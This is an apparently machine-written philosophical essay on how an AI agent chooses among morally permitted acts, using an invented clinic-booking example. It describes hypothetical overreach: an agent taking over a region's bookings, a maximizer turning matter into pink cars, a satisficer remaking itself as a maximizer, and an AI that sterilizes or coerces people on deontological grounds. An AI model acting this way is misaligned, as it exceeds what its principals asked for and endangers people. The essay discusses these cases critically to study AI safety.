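# What selects an AI agent's act within a set of morally permissible options

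## Permission sets and the rules that choose from them

In most situations, a moral theory permits several acts, and the agent still has to do one of them. Someone who has promised to visit a friend this week must not stay home all week, but may go on Tuesday or Thursday and may or may not bring dinner. An AI agent, a program that acts on its own to carry out a task, is in the same position if its makers have given it moral rules to obey. The rules remove some of its options, and something else must select one of the rest.

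The acts open to an agent at a given moment form its *option set*, A. A *permission rule* maps A to the *permission set* P(A), the acts in A that a given moral theory does not forbid. A *selector* then maps P(A) to a single act. Anything that determines which permitted act the agent takes counts as a selector, including a written rule, a second goal, a random draw, or the order in which a program happens to go through its options. Every agent that acts has a selector, whether or not anybody designed it.

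Economists and social choice theorists, who study how groups turn many preferences into one decision, have formal models of both steps, but their "choice functions" often cover only the first. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), for example, analyzes functions that return a subset of the alternatives rather than a single one, and examines when a preference over whole sets could explain the result. Even a complete preference over sets could explain only why the permission set is {x, y} rather than {x}, and would give no reason to do x rather than y.

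The economist Amartya Sen gave a formula for the two steps together, which the blog Socioproctology (2022) quotes. With words in place of most of Sen's letters, it runs:

choice from the menu = M(K(menu), preference)

K is the permission rule, a limit that the person places on herself. Sen's selector, M, then picks the maximal options among those K permits, meaning the ones to which she prefers no other. Her preference need not agree with the moral ranking that shaped K. Many other selectors could replace M.

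### A clinic that wants fewer missed appointments

Suppose an AI agent manages a clinic's bookings, and the director has told it to reduce missed appointments. It has five options. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Act | Value | Footprint | Cost to a human manager | Base frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| R: send reminders | 60 | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |
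| S: send reminders and offer rescheduling | 75 | 5 | 15 | 0.17 |
| L: threaten patients with loss of care | 85 | 30 | 15 | 0.029 |
| T: get every clinic in the region to hand over its bookings by lawful agreement | 100 | 90 | 40 | 0.001 |

*Value* is how good the outcome is by the theory's ranking. *Footprint* is how much the act changes the world, whether for better or worse, beyond the result the director asked for. The next column gives the burden the act would place on a human manager doing this job, in lost evenings and worry, on the same scale as value. *Base frequency* is how often people in such jobs ordinarily choose each act; the five figures add up to 1 and form a *base distribution*.

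T is the *optimum*, the act with the highest value. It is also an *extreme act*, which changes far more of the world than the task needs. It is lawful and threatens nobody, but a director who asked for fewer missed appointments would be surprised to find the clinic running the region's bookings.

### How theories draw the permission set

The strictest permission rule is *maximizing*, which permits only an act with the best outcome. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, says such theories first rank overall states of affairs from best to worst, impartially and in the same order for everyone. They then require each agent always to bring about the highest-ranked state within reach. Most versions use expected value, since agents seldom know exactly what will follow from an act, and the values in the table can be read that way. For the clinic, maximizing gives P(A) = {T}, which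 leaves the selector only one option.

*Satisficing* loosens the rule by accepting any act whose value reaches a set threshold. A threshold of 50 removes N and leaves {R, S, L, T}. An absolute version uses a fixed level, and usually permits the best act if nothing reaches it. A comparative version permits any act within a given margin of the best. In the clinic's case, a margin of 40 permits the same four acts, while a margin of 30 would exclude R, whose value of 60 is 40 below the best act's 100. The threshold need not be set in terms of value. The article *When Enough Is Not Enough: Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* compares Michael Slote's threshold of utility with Richard Chappell's threshold of burden on the agent, finds both inadequate, and proposes that the ratio of utility to burden should be high enough.

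"Satisficing" has a second sense, which concerns motive. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, describes two people who knowingly choose a good enough option over a better one. Suzy does so because the good enough option gets her what she really wants. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but the better option would violate someone's rights or sacrifice something else she cares about. Tucker counts only Suzy's choice as satisficing. On his reading, published defences of satisficing almost always defend choices like Mary's. He concedes that nobody has yet produced a good argument for choosing as Suzy does, but he thinks the main objections to it also fail. The threshold in the clinic case is a satisficing rule only in the first sense, because it determines what the agent may do, but not its motives or whether it turns down the better option.

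An *agent-centred prerogative* is a permission to do less than the best when the best would cost the agent too much. The idea is Scheffler's, and his version is exact enough to calculate with. The agent may give its own interests some fixed extra weight, here called m. It may then do a less good act, provided that the shortfall in value against each better act is no more than m times the extra sacrifice that the better act would demand. Writing V for value and c for personal cost, act a is permitted if, for every better act b that the agent could do instead,

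V(b) − V(a) ≤ m × (c(b) − c(a)).

A human manager with m = 3 may not do nothing, because reminders (R) would bring 60 more in value for 5 more in cost, and 60 exceeds 15 (3 × 5). Sending reminders passes against every better act. L comes closest to ruling it out, with 25 more in value for 10 more in cost, but 25 is less than 30 (3 × 10). The prerogative does not permit S, because L scores 10 higher at the same cost to the manager, so no sacrifice excuses the shortfall. L itself passes, because T would bring only 15 more in value at a further cost of 25. The permission set is therefore {R, L, T}, which includes the threats but not the friendlier rescheduling.

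Most people would also want a *constraint*, a rule that forbids a kind of act even when that act would have the best outcome. The standard example is that one may not murder one innocent person to stop somebody else from murdering five. Scheffler, who calls such rules agent-centred restrictions, grants that they are intuitively appealing but doubts that anyone has found a good rationale for them. He objects that saying the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm does little more than restate the rule. His own "hybrid" theory therefore keeps the prerogative but drops the constraints, whereas ordinary morality includes both.

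With a constraint against threats, L is no longer permitted, despite its 85. S becomes permitted if forbidden acts no longer count as alternatives for the manager, because the only better act left to compare it with is T, which adds 25 in value and 25 in cost, far inside the limit of 75. Whether an act is permitted can thus depend on what else is on the menu. In the passage that Socioproctology quotes, Sen makes the related point that whether a self-imposed limit can be redescribed as the pursuit of a single "as if" preference depends on this kind of menu dependence.

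| Permission rule | P(A) for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Maximizing | {T} |
| Threshold of 50 | {R, S, L, T} |
| Prerogative, m = 3 | {R, L, T} |
| Prerogative, m = 3, with a constraint against threats | {R, S, T} |
| Threshold of 50, with a constraint against threats | {R, S, T} |

The last row is the rule for the clinic's agent. The prerogative happens to give the same set, but it depends on the agent having costs of its own. Without them, the right-hand side of the inequality is always zero, and the prerogative permits no act worse than the best one the constraints allow. A threshold works the same way for a person and a program. T appears in every row, and a short proof shows why it nearly always does.

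### Permitted acts need not be equally good

R, S and T can all be permitted even though one is morally better than the others. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, long encouraged people to overlook this. Its traditional scheme calls an act optional when neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out that writers regularly labelled such acts "indifferent". But it may be optional for a lecturer to attend a faculty meeting and still matter whether she goes. Standard deontic logic, the most widely studied system, can express that going is optional but not that going is better.

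In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts*, Paul McNamara describes a case in which he has a duty to contact someone about business and can do so by email, by telephone or in person. Any of the three fulfills the duty, so he must use one of them, but no particular one. More personal contact is morally better, so email is the least he can do and meeting in person is what morality recommends. Each of the three is optional, but none is morally indifferent. McNamara contrasts them with wearing black socks, which we can easily imagine has no moral weight.

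The clinic has the same structure. The agent must do R, S or T, but has no duty to do any particular one of them. R is the minimum. S and T go beyond it, so in McNamara's terms they are beyond the call of duty. R and S are both "permissibly suboptimal" because they are allowed but fall short of T. S fits both descriptions without contradiction because it goes beyond R but falls short of T.

*Supererogation* means doing more good than morality requires. Philosophers took up the topic again after J. O. Urmson's 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes" challenged the old division of acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others does something that nobody could demand of him, and "permitted" describes his act poorly, especially if the word also means "indifferent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002)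 describes a continuing dispute over how much the term should cover. A narrow reading covers only acts that involve real sacrifice or risk for the agent, as the soldier's does, while a wide one includes small favours and acts of tact. The wide reading is more useful for ranking acts within a permission set because it depends only on whether an act does more good than it had to.

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa defined indifference more narrowly, in a passage the same entry quotes. An act is indifferent only if doing it and not doing it are both morally neutral. By that test, the choice between black and blue type for the clinic's reminders is probably indifferent, but offering to reschedule is not, because it improves the outcome by 15.

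English uses "must" for what is required and "ought" for what is recommended. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, yet standard deontic logic treats it as a contradiction because it defines permission as the absence of an "ought" to the contrary. If "must" and "ought" are separate notions, a theory can permit R and still recommend T. The permission set is then ordered from better to worse, and the selector determines whether the agent takes that order into account.

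The threshold and the constraint leave the clinic's agent with three permissible acts, and neither rule determines which one it does. A human manager might weigh her own evenings against the good of the patients, or might pick one option with no reason to prefer it to the others. A program might stop at the first act that passes. The agent fully complies with its permission rule whether it does R, which sends the clinic's patients a message before their appointments, or T, which gives one agent control of a whole region's bookings.

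## Why the best act is nearly always permitted

T, the best act, has been in every permission set so far. Neither a threshold nor extra weight for the manager's own losses removed it. Rules of these kinds forbid an act only when it falls too far short of a better one, so they can't forbid the best act.

### A short proof

Let V(x) be the value of act x, as before, and consider any rule of this form:

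forbid x only if some available act y has V(y) − V(x) > t(x, y), where t(x, y) ≥ 0.

Here t is the largest shortfall in value that the rule allows, which can be fixed or vary with the pair of acts. If x\* is the best available act, then V(y) − V(x\*) is at most zero for every available act y. Since t is at least zero, this difference never exceeds t, so the rule never forbids x\*. The same is true of every act that ties for best.

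A maximizer may do x\* and nothing worse. A looser rule of this form permits everything a maximizer may do, including x\*, and perhaps other acts.

The best act is permitted under both a fixed t and the prerogative. With a fixed t, every act better than a permitted one is also permitted. The prerogative lacks this property because its tolerance varies with cost, so with a multiplier of 3 it permitted the reminders (R) and the threats (L) but not the rescheduling (S), which lies between them in value.

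The proof requires that a best act exist, which is always true when there are finitely many options. The rule must also compare acts by the same ranking that makes x\* the best, and its tolerance must never be negative. Most published theories meet these conditions, though sometimes only because of a single word.

### Satisficing, prerogatives and dual rankings

Michael Slote proposed a satisficing form of consequentialism in 1984. The comparative version fits the formula directly, with t as the permitted margin. The absolute version forbids an act that falls short of a fixed level only when a better act is available, so it too never forbids the best act. *Satisficing and substantive values* describes an agent who can raise a bad situation to just above the fixed level. On either version, he need not bring about the best outcome, "though of course he may".

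Satisficing can also be a theory of rational choice, and there too it usually permits choosing an option that is good enough without requiring it. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, observes that nobody thinks you ought to pass up an option you know to be the best merely because a worse one is good enough. He notes, though, that Philip Pettit worded his rule as an instruction to choose, roughly, the first option above a threshold. If the clinic's agent went through its options in the table's order with a threshold of 50, Pettit's rule would require R and so forbid T. The proof does not cover this rule, because the rule forbids T for coming later in the list, not for being worse than another option.

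Scheffler has the agent compare a less good outcome only with "each of the superior outcomes he could instead promote". Suppose the rule also compared each act with worse alternatives. T brings 40 more in value than R, but a human manager would lose a further 35 by doing it. With a multiplier of 2, that loss counts as 70, which exceeds the gain, so the rule would forbid her to do T. In the proof's terms, the tolerance would have fallen to −70. Such a rule would ban self-sacrifice, which Scheffler plainly does not intend. He says that bringing about the best available state of affairs is always permissible, and he calls an agent's conduct supererogatory if he willingly gives up his own projects to do so. In a footnote he describes another version of the prerogative, which permits only outcomes that rank at least as high as the best one the agent could produce while favouring his own interests.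 The best available outcome always meets that condition.

Dual-ranking views, which Douglas Portmore has defended, rank the options twice, once by moral reasons and once by all the agent's reasons, including personal ones. On these views, an act is forbidden only if some alternative ranks higher on both lists. No alternative ranks higher than the morally best act on the moral list, so that act is permitted even if it ranks low on the other.

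These views are close relatives of the prerogative. Suppose the moral list ranks acts by V, and the other list by V − m × c, which is value minus weighted personal cost. Then y ranks above x on both lists exactly when y is better than x and

V(y) − V(x) > m × (c(y) − c(x)).

This is the condition under which the prerogative forbids x, so the two rules permit the same acts. But Portmore's moral ranking can differ from one agent to another, and it can rank an act lower for an agent because that agent would be making the threats. The proof then shows that the act at the top of that agent's ranking is permitted, and this may not be the act with the best outcome from an impartial standpoint.

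*When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes that the ratio of utility to burden should be high enough, which may be a real exception. If each act has to pass that test on its own, a required ratio of 3 would forbid T. T's ratio is 2.5 (100/40), the lowest of the clinic's useful acts, compared with 12 for R and 5 for S. If the ratio only determines how much more good morality can demand of someone, T stays permissible.

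### An agent with no costs of its own

With a multiplier of 2 and a constraint that removes the threats, the prerogative works out as follows for a human manager.

| Act | Better act | Shortfall in value | 2 × extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | R | 60 | 10 | N forbidden |
| R | S | 15 | 20 | passes |
| R | T | 40 | 70 | passes |
| S | T | 25 | 50 | passes |
| T | none | – | – | passes |

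The permission set is {R, S, T}. Lowering the multiplier to 1 would remove R, and raising it to 12 would add N, but no multiplier would remove T.

For an agent with nothing to sacrifice, the fourth column would contain only zeros, and only T would pass. A rule meant to make morality less demanding would then require the best lawful act every time. The human manager could decline to take over the region's bookings because the work would take up her evenings and worry her. An AI agent doing her job would have no such burden, so it could not decline for that reason.

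Electricity and computing time are poor candidates for a burden on the AI that would fill the gap, since the clinic pays for them and the value of the outcome already includes them. Scheffler's rationale points instead to the agent's own commitments. People care about their commitments independently of how much these matter from an impartial standpoint, and he thinks morality should leave room for that. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, stresses that this room extends beyond self-interest to everything the agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being at the expense of the general good. On that reading, an AI would need wants of its own to have a prerogative, but it would not need to suffer.

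The agent could not cite the director's assigned goal as a reason to do R instead of T, because T also reduces missed appointments at this clinic. An assigned goal makes a difference only where the best act conflicts with it. A designer could get {R, S, T} back by writing artificial costs into the program, using the figures for a human manager, but Scheffler's justification for those figures would not apply, since the agent would have no commitments for them to protect. Even then, T would still be in the set. Scheffler considers an agent whose project simply is to bring about the best state of affairs, and finds that project "entirely permissible".

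Two other ways of excusing the agent also fail. Henry Sidgwick argued that each person is most able to provide for their own happiness because they know their own desires best. An AI agent likewise knows its own clinic best. But Scheffler distinguishes this argument from a prerogative, because it predicts only that looking after one's own affairs will usually have the best results. When T has better results, the argument supports T. Scheffler also considers a "protected zone", which would require an agent to do the best act for, say, half the time and let it do anything for the other half. This would let an AI choose R, because it does not depend on what the agent would sacrifice. It would also let the AI make threats, and Scheffler rejects it partly because it places no moral limits on what the agent does inside the zone.

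### Some of the added acts are bad

A looser rule always permits the best act, but it can also permit acts that are hard to defend. Ben Bradley, in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), objects that satisficing permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose a colleague has already set up rescheduling at the clinic, which will lead to an outcome worth 75 if the agent does nothing. The agent switches the rescheduling off, leaving only the reminders, worth 60. This helps no one, yet a threshold of 50 permits it.

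Tenenbaum finds a similar problem in theories of rational choice. Someone selling a house may reasonably settle for $150,000 when she could probably get more by holding out. But if a buyer writes down two offers, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000, she would be irrational to take the lower, other things being equal. Holding out brings anxiety and delay, while choosing the higher of two written offers brings neither. A rule that permits anything good enough would permit the lower price in both cases. A narrower rule can distinguish them by permitting less than the best only when something about the situation justifies it. Tenenbaum points out that a defender of maximizing can then say the seller in the first case is maximizing too, because she accepts less money but does best overall once she counts her peace of mind.

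Chappell (2017) avoids the sabotage case by starting from a different motive for satisficing. On his account, an agent may do less than the best when the best would be too much to ask, and a theory of blameworthiness determines what counts as good enough. Leaving a colleague's rescheduling alone requires nothing of the agent, so on this view the agent has no excuse for switching the rescheduling off.

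This is a good reply for people, but it creates a difficulty for an AI without burdens. If nothing is too much to ask of the agent, Chappell's version requires T, just as the prerogative did. A plain threshold on value still permits R, but it also permits the sabotage. A designer who wants to permit R but not the sabotage could add a constraint, which no threshold supplies, against leaving things worse than they would have been without the agent.

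The prerogative also permits some acts that it shouldn't. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan (1984) criticizes three attempts to justify favouring one's own projects over the general good, including Scheffler's. His best-known objection to the prerogative is that it would permit people to do harm for their own benefit, not merely to withhold help. The formula doesn't depend on who causes a loss. Suppose the manager can sell her patients' telephone numbers, gaining 10 for herself but lowering overall value by 15. By refraining, she would forgo 10, which a multiplier of 2 turns into 20. This is more than the 15 lost in overall value, so the prerogative permits the sale.

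Scheffler modified the prerogative in response to the objection, in an essay added to the revised edition of his book. He had already suggested in the original text that people who voluntarily take on an obligation ordinarily lose the right to give their own interests extra weight against the interests of those they are bound to. This partly answers the objection, because a manager who has undertaken to look after her patients could then count her gain no more heavily than their losses, and the sale would be wrong. It would not protect strangers, however. A broader repair would use a smaller multiplier for harm that the agent inflicts than for harm it fails to prevent, but this brings back a distinction for which Scheffler found no persuasive rationale. Either repair would remove some of the acts that the prerogative adds to the permissible set, without changing T.

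### When the threshold is a probability

Agents are seldom certain that a plan will work, so a designer might set the threshold as a probability of success. GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization* discusses an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. The outcome scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so additional pink cars add nothing to the score. A maximizer with this goal might still not stop after painting one car, because a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 0.999 chance, and spending more energy might always raise the chance a little further. A maximizer will turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so makes it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink.

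Suppose instead that the AI may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. It may now paint one car and stop, which is an improvement. However, the rule also permits a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, and doesn't limit what the AI may use up to gain the extra certainty.

A satisficing agent that can modify itself might also replace itself with a maximizer, since doing so is probably good enough by its own standard, according to a GreaterWrong page. The page therefore describes satisficing as "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer can approve of its present way of deciding and of other ways too. An agent that starts with many permissible plans could turn itself into one that accepts only the most extreme.

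### What does remove the optimum

No act is better than the best one, so a rule that forbids it must do so for another reason, such as a constraint. The constraint against threats doesn't rule out T, but a constraint against taking over other clinics' bookings, even by agreement, would. Once T and L are both ruled out, S has the highest value of the remaining acts, and the proof applies to S.

A ceiling on value, by contrast, can exclude the best act. If the agent may not do anything worth more than 80, both L and T are ruled out. This would be odd as a moral rule, since it forbids an act simply for being too good. It would also rule out a harmless change to the wording of the reminders if that change raised the value to 90. Some designs for AI agents still use ceilings, by giving the agent a target range for its results.

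Limits on means are easier to justify. The director could restrict the agent to the clinic's own staff and records, which would rule out T whatever its value. How well such a limit works depends on its wording. For example, an agent that is allowed to use the clinic's email account could still write to the other clinics and ask for their bookings.

Scheffler finds it deeply plausible that one may always do what would lead to the best available outcome, and he thinks this is largely why utilitarianism persists despite its faults. Anyone who forbids T, the best option, on moral grounds has to explain why it is wrong to make things go as well as possible. The director may not need to argue that T is wrong, because she can object that she never asked for it.

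In many situations the optimum is not extreme, so there is no need to remove it. If the other clinics had no bookings to hand over, S would be the best act that threatens nobody, with a footprint of only 5. The best act tends to be extreme when value keeps rising with scale, as it does for the clinic, or with certainty, as it does for the pink car. A different ranking can also change which act is best. If every point of footprint took one point off an act's value, S would lead with 70 and T would fall to 10.

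### Constraints do not guarantee safety

D’Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI that obeys the right moral constraints may still be unsafe, although constraints can forbid even the best act. Deontology is the family of moral theories that base duties and permissions mainly on something other than how good an act's results are. D’Alessandro counts an AI as safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, and he focuses on extreme harms such as human extinction.

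Much of his argument concerns moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming are much stronger, though not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for benefiting. On this view, killing one person to save one other is wrong, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable. Having a child causes both the pains and the pleasures of a new person's life, so it both harms and benefits that person. If harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the good in a typical life is not dramatically greater than the bad, then having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reached the same conclusion from the premise that most lives are very bad, which this argument does not need.

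An AI that accepted the argument would not necessarily try to stop everyone else from having children, because deontologists usually hold that each agent's duties concern only its own acts. But D'Alessandro describes ways in which the AI could still become dangerous. It might expect people to use it to help create enormous numbers of new beings, for instance by settling other galaxies, and regard that help as a future wrong of its own. If it aimed to minimize its own wrongs, it might disable about 10¹⁰ living people to avoid bringing 10²³ or more into existence. If it refused to do anything wrong along the way, it might still judge nonlethal sterilization permissible. Or it might prefer a world in which people follow the rule, and try to persuade them. It would need to convince only a few leaders who could persuade or coerce the rest.

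Several steps here are open to doubt, and D'Alessandro does not claim that deontologists must accept them all. He discusses a related argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, on which the same asymmetries seem to require us to do as little as possible, because almost everything we do changes who will be born and therefore who will suffer. He believes a good answer is that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. He also expects that most people would give up their version of a theory if it implied that they should risk human extinction. He worries that an AI may lack the common sense, or not feel the social pressure, that would make it do the same. He does not estimate how likely a real system is to reason this way, but even if the probability is low, the argument shows that a rule against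 harm can itself supply a reason for drastic action.

The obvious remedy is to add a second layer of safety rules, such as "never kill people", and have the AI choose the option its moral theory ranks highest among those the rules allow. D'Alessandro replies that such rules are hard to apply when acts carry risk. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm. Even R might, if a reminder reveals a patient's illness to a violent relative. A ban on any risk of serious harm would therefore leave the agent unable to act. A ban on risks above some threshold would let it act, but any threshold is arbitrary, and the ban gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. For example, an agent forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction must still be able to recognize that extinction is worse.

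D'Alessandro also considers weakening the asymmetry, so that a harm counts only twice as much as a benefit of the same size. Having children might then be permissible. But the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, which always permits the act with the best outcome.

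## How people choose when morality leaves several acts open

A clinic manager who is morally permitted to do R, S or T usually chooses one without much trouble. Philosophers disagree about how she does so. She might simply pick one, follow her desires, commit herself to something, or act on nonmoral reasons. Several of these accounts were first developed to explain choices between options that are tied or that nobody can rank, and they fit less well when one permitted act is better than another.

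### Picking between equal options

The usual example of a tie is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two identical piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, who never wrote about it, and the problem is much older. Aristotle mentions a man, equally hungry and thirsty, who stands between food and drink. The medieval Persian scholar al-Ghazali imagined a man who longs for two identical dates but can have only one, and thought he would surely take one of them.

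In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish *choosing*, which is deciding between options for reasons, from *picking*, which people do when they are strictly indifferent between the options, as a shopper is in front of a row of Campbell's soup cans. The shopper has a reason to take a can of soup, but she neither has nor needs a reason to take a particular can. Tucker points out that in such cases a single reason supports both options. If a crude utilitarian can give 50 units of well-being to Joe or to Jack but not to both, the gain of 50 justifies helping Joe instead of Jack, and it justifies the reverse equally well.

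Picking only partly explains the second step. It explains why taking the left-hand can isn't irrational, but not what made the shopper's hand go left. Leibniz thought that tiny unconscious perceptions determine the choice. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, discuss a more recent answer by the philosopher Champagne, who concludes that either two options never have exactly equal utility or people rely on something other than reasoning, such as the will.

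### The small-improvement test

Being strictly indifferent between two options means judging them equally good, not just being unable to say which is better. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) tests whether two options are equal by improving one of them. Suppose you taste lemon sorbet and apple pie and find neither tastier. You then add enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely tastier than before. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, the improved pie would be tastier than the sorbet. But you may still find neither tastier, in which case the sorbet and the plain pie were not equal. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgments.

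The clinic manager's options can be strictly equal. If she counts each point of personal cost as one point of value, S comes to 60 (75 − 15) and so does T (100 − 40). Adding one point to S would make it the better option. A choice between two careers is often different, because a slightly higher salary in one doesn't make it the better option.

Philosophers explain these cases in several ways. On one view, either one option is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Chang replies that people have authority over what tastes better to them right now, so ignorance can't explain the sorbet case. John Broome thinks it is vague which option is better, just as it is vague how many grains of sand make a heap. Joseph Raz held that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

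Chang thinks the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. Two options are on a par when there is a real difference in value between them that favours neither. They are typically very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Two options can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. The sorbet is on a par with both the plain pie and the pie with cream, but the pie with cream is better than the plain one.

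### Wants

Raz built an account of action on such cases in "Incommensurability and Agency" (1997). On his view, reasons typically make options *eligible*, meaning that it would make sense to take them, but don't require a person to take a particular one. The choice among them then depends on the person's will. Swanepoel and Corks quote Raz as writing that "we choose what we want, from among the most eligible options". The manager may have no exact way to weigh a lost evening against a kept appointment, so that R and T are both eligible. She then sends the reminders because she doesn't want to run a region.

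It is unclear what a want contributes here. If wanting something is a reason to do it, the manager should have weighed that reason with the others, so reasons settled her choice after all. If it isn't a reason, it explains what she does without justifying it. Raz can accept this, since whatever made R eligible already justifies doing it. But T was eligible too, so a manager who wanted to run the region would be just as justified, and the account gives no ground for preferring one want to the other.

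### Commitment

Chang thinks that a person whose reasons have run out can create a new one by committing herself, and need not just follow a want or toss a coin. Someone torn between philosophy and law might put her will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, giving herself a new reason to choose it. Chang calls this a *will-based* reason, as opposed to *given* reasons, which come from the facts or from the person's desires. People can also drift into an option without committing to it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of someone who drifts into a relationship with Harry. This person intends to be with Harry, but he remains on a par with Tom and Dick, whereas committing to him would make him the best person to spend a life with.

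She argues that commitments of this kind are not just beliefs, desires or plans, because they involve willing something to be a reason. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, just as stipulating what a word means presupposes that one can give it that meaning. And it would be strange if some principle independent of the will made willing a mere trigger for reasons the person already had. She concludes that if commitments change our reasons, they do so by creating new, will-based ones.

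A critic can say that commitments change what people do without changing what they have reason to do. A more serious difficulty is explaining why someone makes a particular commitment. The would-be philosopher had no stronger reason to commit to philosophy than to law, so her commitment looks like a pick made one step earlier. Chang answers that when people commit, they make themselves into particular agents who care about particular things. This explains why a commitment matters once someone has made it, but it doesn't explain why she committed to philosophy rather than law.

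Chang also holds that will-based reasons apply only when the given reasons are on a par. If T is better than R all things considered, the manager can't make R the better choice by committing to it.

### Reasons outside morality

R can still rank first if the manager also has nonmoral reasons. Douglas Portmore's second ranking, which orders acts by all of a person's reasons, can be used to choose among permissible acts as well as to determine which acts are permissible. If the manager gives her own costs double weight, R scores 50, S scores 45 and T scores 20, so she has most reason overall to do R even though T is morally best.

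This answer implies that a manager who gives up her evenings to do T acts generously but against the balance of her reasons. It seems wrong to call someone irrational for doing what is morally most admirable. One could say instead that moral and personal reasons can be compared only roughly, so R and T can both rank highest. But then something else has to determine which one she chooses.

Joshua Gert avoids calling the generous manager irrational by distinguishing two kinds of strength in reasons. Tucker adapts the distinction. A reason has *requiring* strength if it would be a mistake to go against it when nothing opposes it. The pain of an operation has requiring strength, and only something like saving one's life can make having the operation appropriate. A reason has *justifying* strength if it makes an option appropriate when nothing opposes it. Gert argues that a reason can justify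 more than it requires, and he sometimes argues that it can justify without requiring anything. The good that T would do could then justify the manager's sacrifice without requiring it.

Shelly Kagan found it hard to imagine how a reason could justify an act without requiring it. Tucker replies that making an act appropriate is different from making its omission inappropriate, and that nobody has shown that whatever does one must do the other. He uses this distinction to defend accepting less than the best. On his proposed principle, the extra value of a better option requires people to take it only if the alternative isn't good enough. If the alternative is good enough, the extra value only justifies taking the better option.

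Ben Bradley objected that satisficing permits people to pass up the best option for no reason. Tucker replies with the case of a person who can have either 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one. The 9 million is a reason to take the smaller amount, and so a reason to pass up the larger. But the larger amount contains the same 9 million, so the reason supports taking either. It can show that the person is free to take the smaller amount, but not why she would. Gert's distinction leaves the manager in the same position. She makes no mistake whether she does R or T, and she needs a want, a commitment or a pick to settle on one.

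### When arbitrariness is a fault

Nobody minds if a shopper picks a can of soup, taking one rather than another for no reason. Picking can be sensible even when a great deal is at stake, for example if someone must open one of two doors with very different things behind them and has no clue which is which. It can also be sensible when one option is probably better but comparing them would take too long, as when a traveller books one of many decent hotels.

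None of this applies to R and T. They differ by 40 in value and 88 in footprint, so they are not interchangeable like two cans of soup. Unlike the person at the doors, the agent knows about the difference. It has also already compared the two options, so picking would save it no effort.

The clinic's case is closer to Tenenbaum's example of the house seller, who would be irrational to take the lower of two written offers just because it was good enough. An agent that did R without any reason to prefer it to T would make the same mistake.

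Philosophers also disagree about picking when the options are incomparable or on a par. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, says that flipping a coin is always permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, if one goes only by how the options relate to each other. She says it is never permissible in hard choices, by which she means choices between options on a par. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks this goes too far. Wang finds nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, but thinks it would be unfitting for Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, likewise treats very small and very big decisions separately, and thinks standard decision theory fits mainly the ones in between. By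 big decisions she means those that transform the person who makes them.

Wang is more persuasive about the holidays, because little depends on them and the traveller will be content either way. But if picking between R and T is a fault, it is because the agent ignores a known difference in value, and an agent that considers this difference has a reason to do T.

### An agent with nothing of its own

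Suppose the clinic's agent has no wants, commitments or personal interests. The table compares it with a manager who gives her own losses double weight.

| What decides | Human manager | Agent with nothing of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | applies only if her options tie | doesn't apply, since T is better |
| Wants | whichever eligible act she wants | no want to decide |
| Commitment | whatever she commits to, if the options are on a par | no commitment, and no parity |
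| All reasons ranked together | R (50, against 45 for S and 20 for T) | T (100, against 75 for S and 60 for R) |
| Justifying and requiring reasons | leaves R, S and T open | leaves R, S and T open |

If an agent has no personal sacrifices to weigh, its ranking of acts by all reasons is the same as its moral ranking, much as the prerogative became a requirement to do the best act. If the extra value of T justifies doing T without requiring it, the agent makes no mistake by doing R. But the only difference between T and R that the agent can treat as a reason favours T. It can follow that reason or choose by some method unrelated to reasons.

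Several philosophers argue that today's machines lack what the human accounts rely on. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that robots can't create reasons by commitment. They add that parity would be especially hard for robots to handle because, unlike equality and betterness, it isn't transitive. Swanepoel and Corks argue that AI systems lack a hallmark of agency, the ability to break a tie by creating a reason. The systems they examine often combine several neural networks that vote on an answer. For a yes-or-no question, the designer can avoid ties by using an odd number of networks, but this doesn't give the system any new reason for its answer.

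These arguments are based on how the systems work and what commitment is, not on experiments. A language model can write that it cares about patients' privacy and then act accordingly for the rest of a task. Whether that counts as commitment depends on whether the model is someone who can commit, and its behaviour alone can't establish that.

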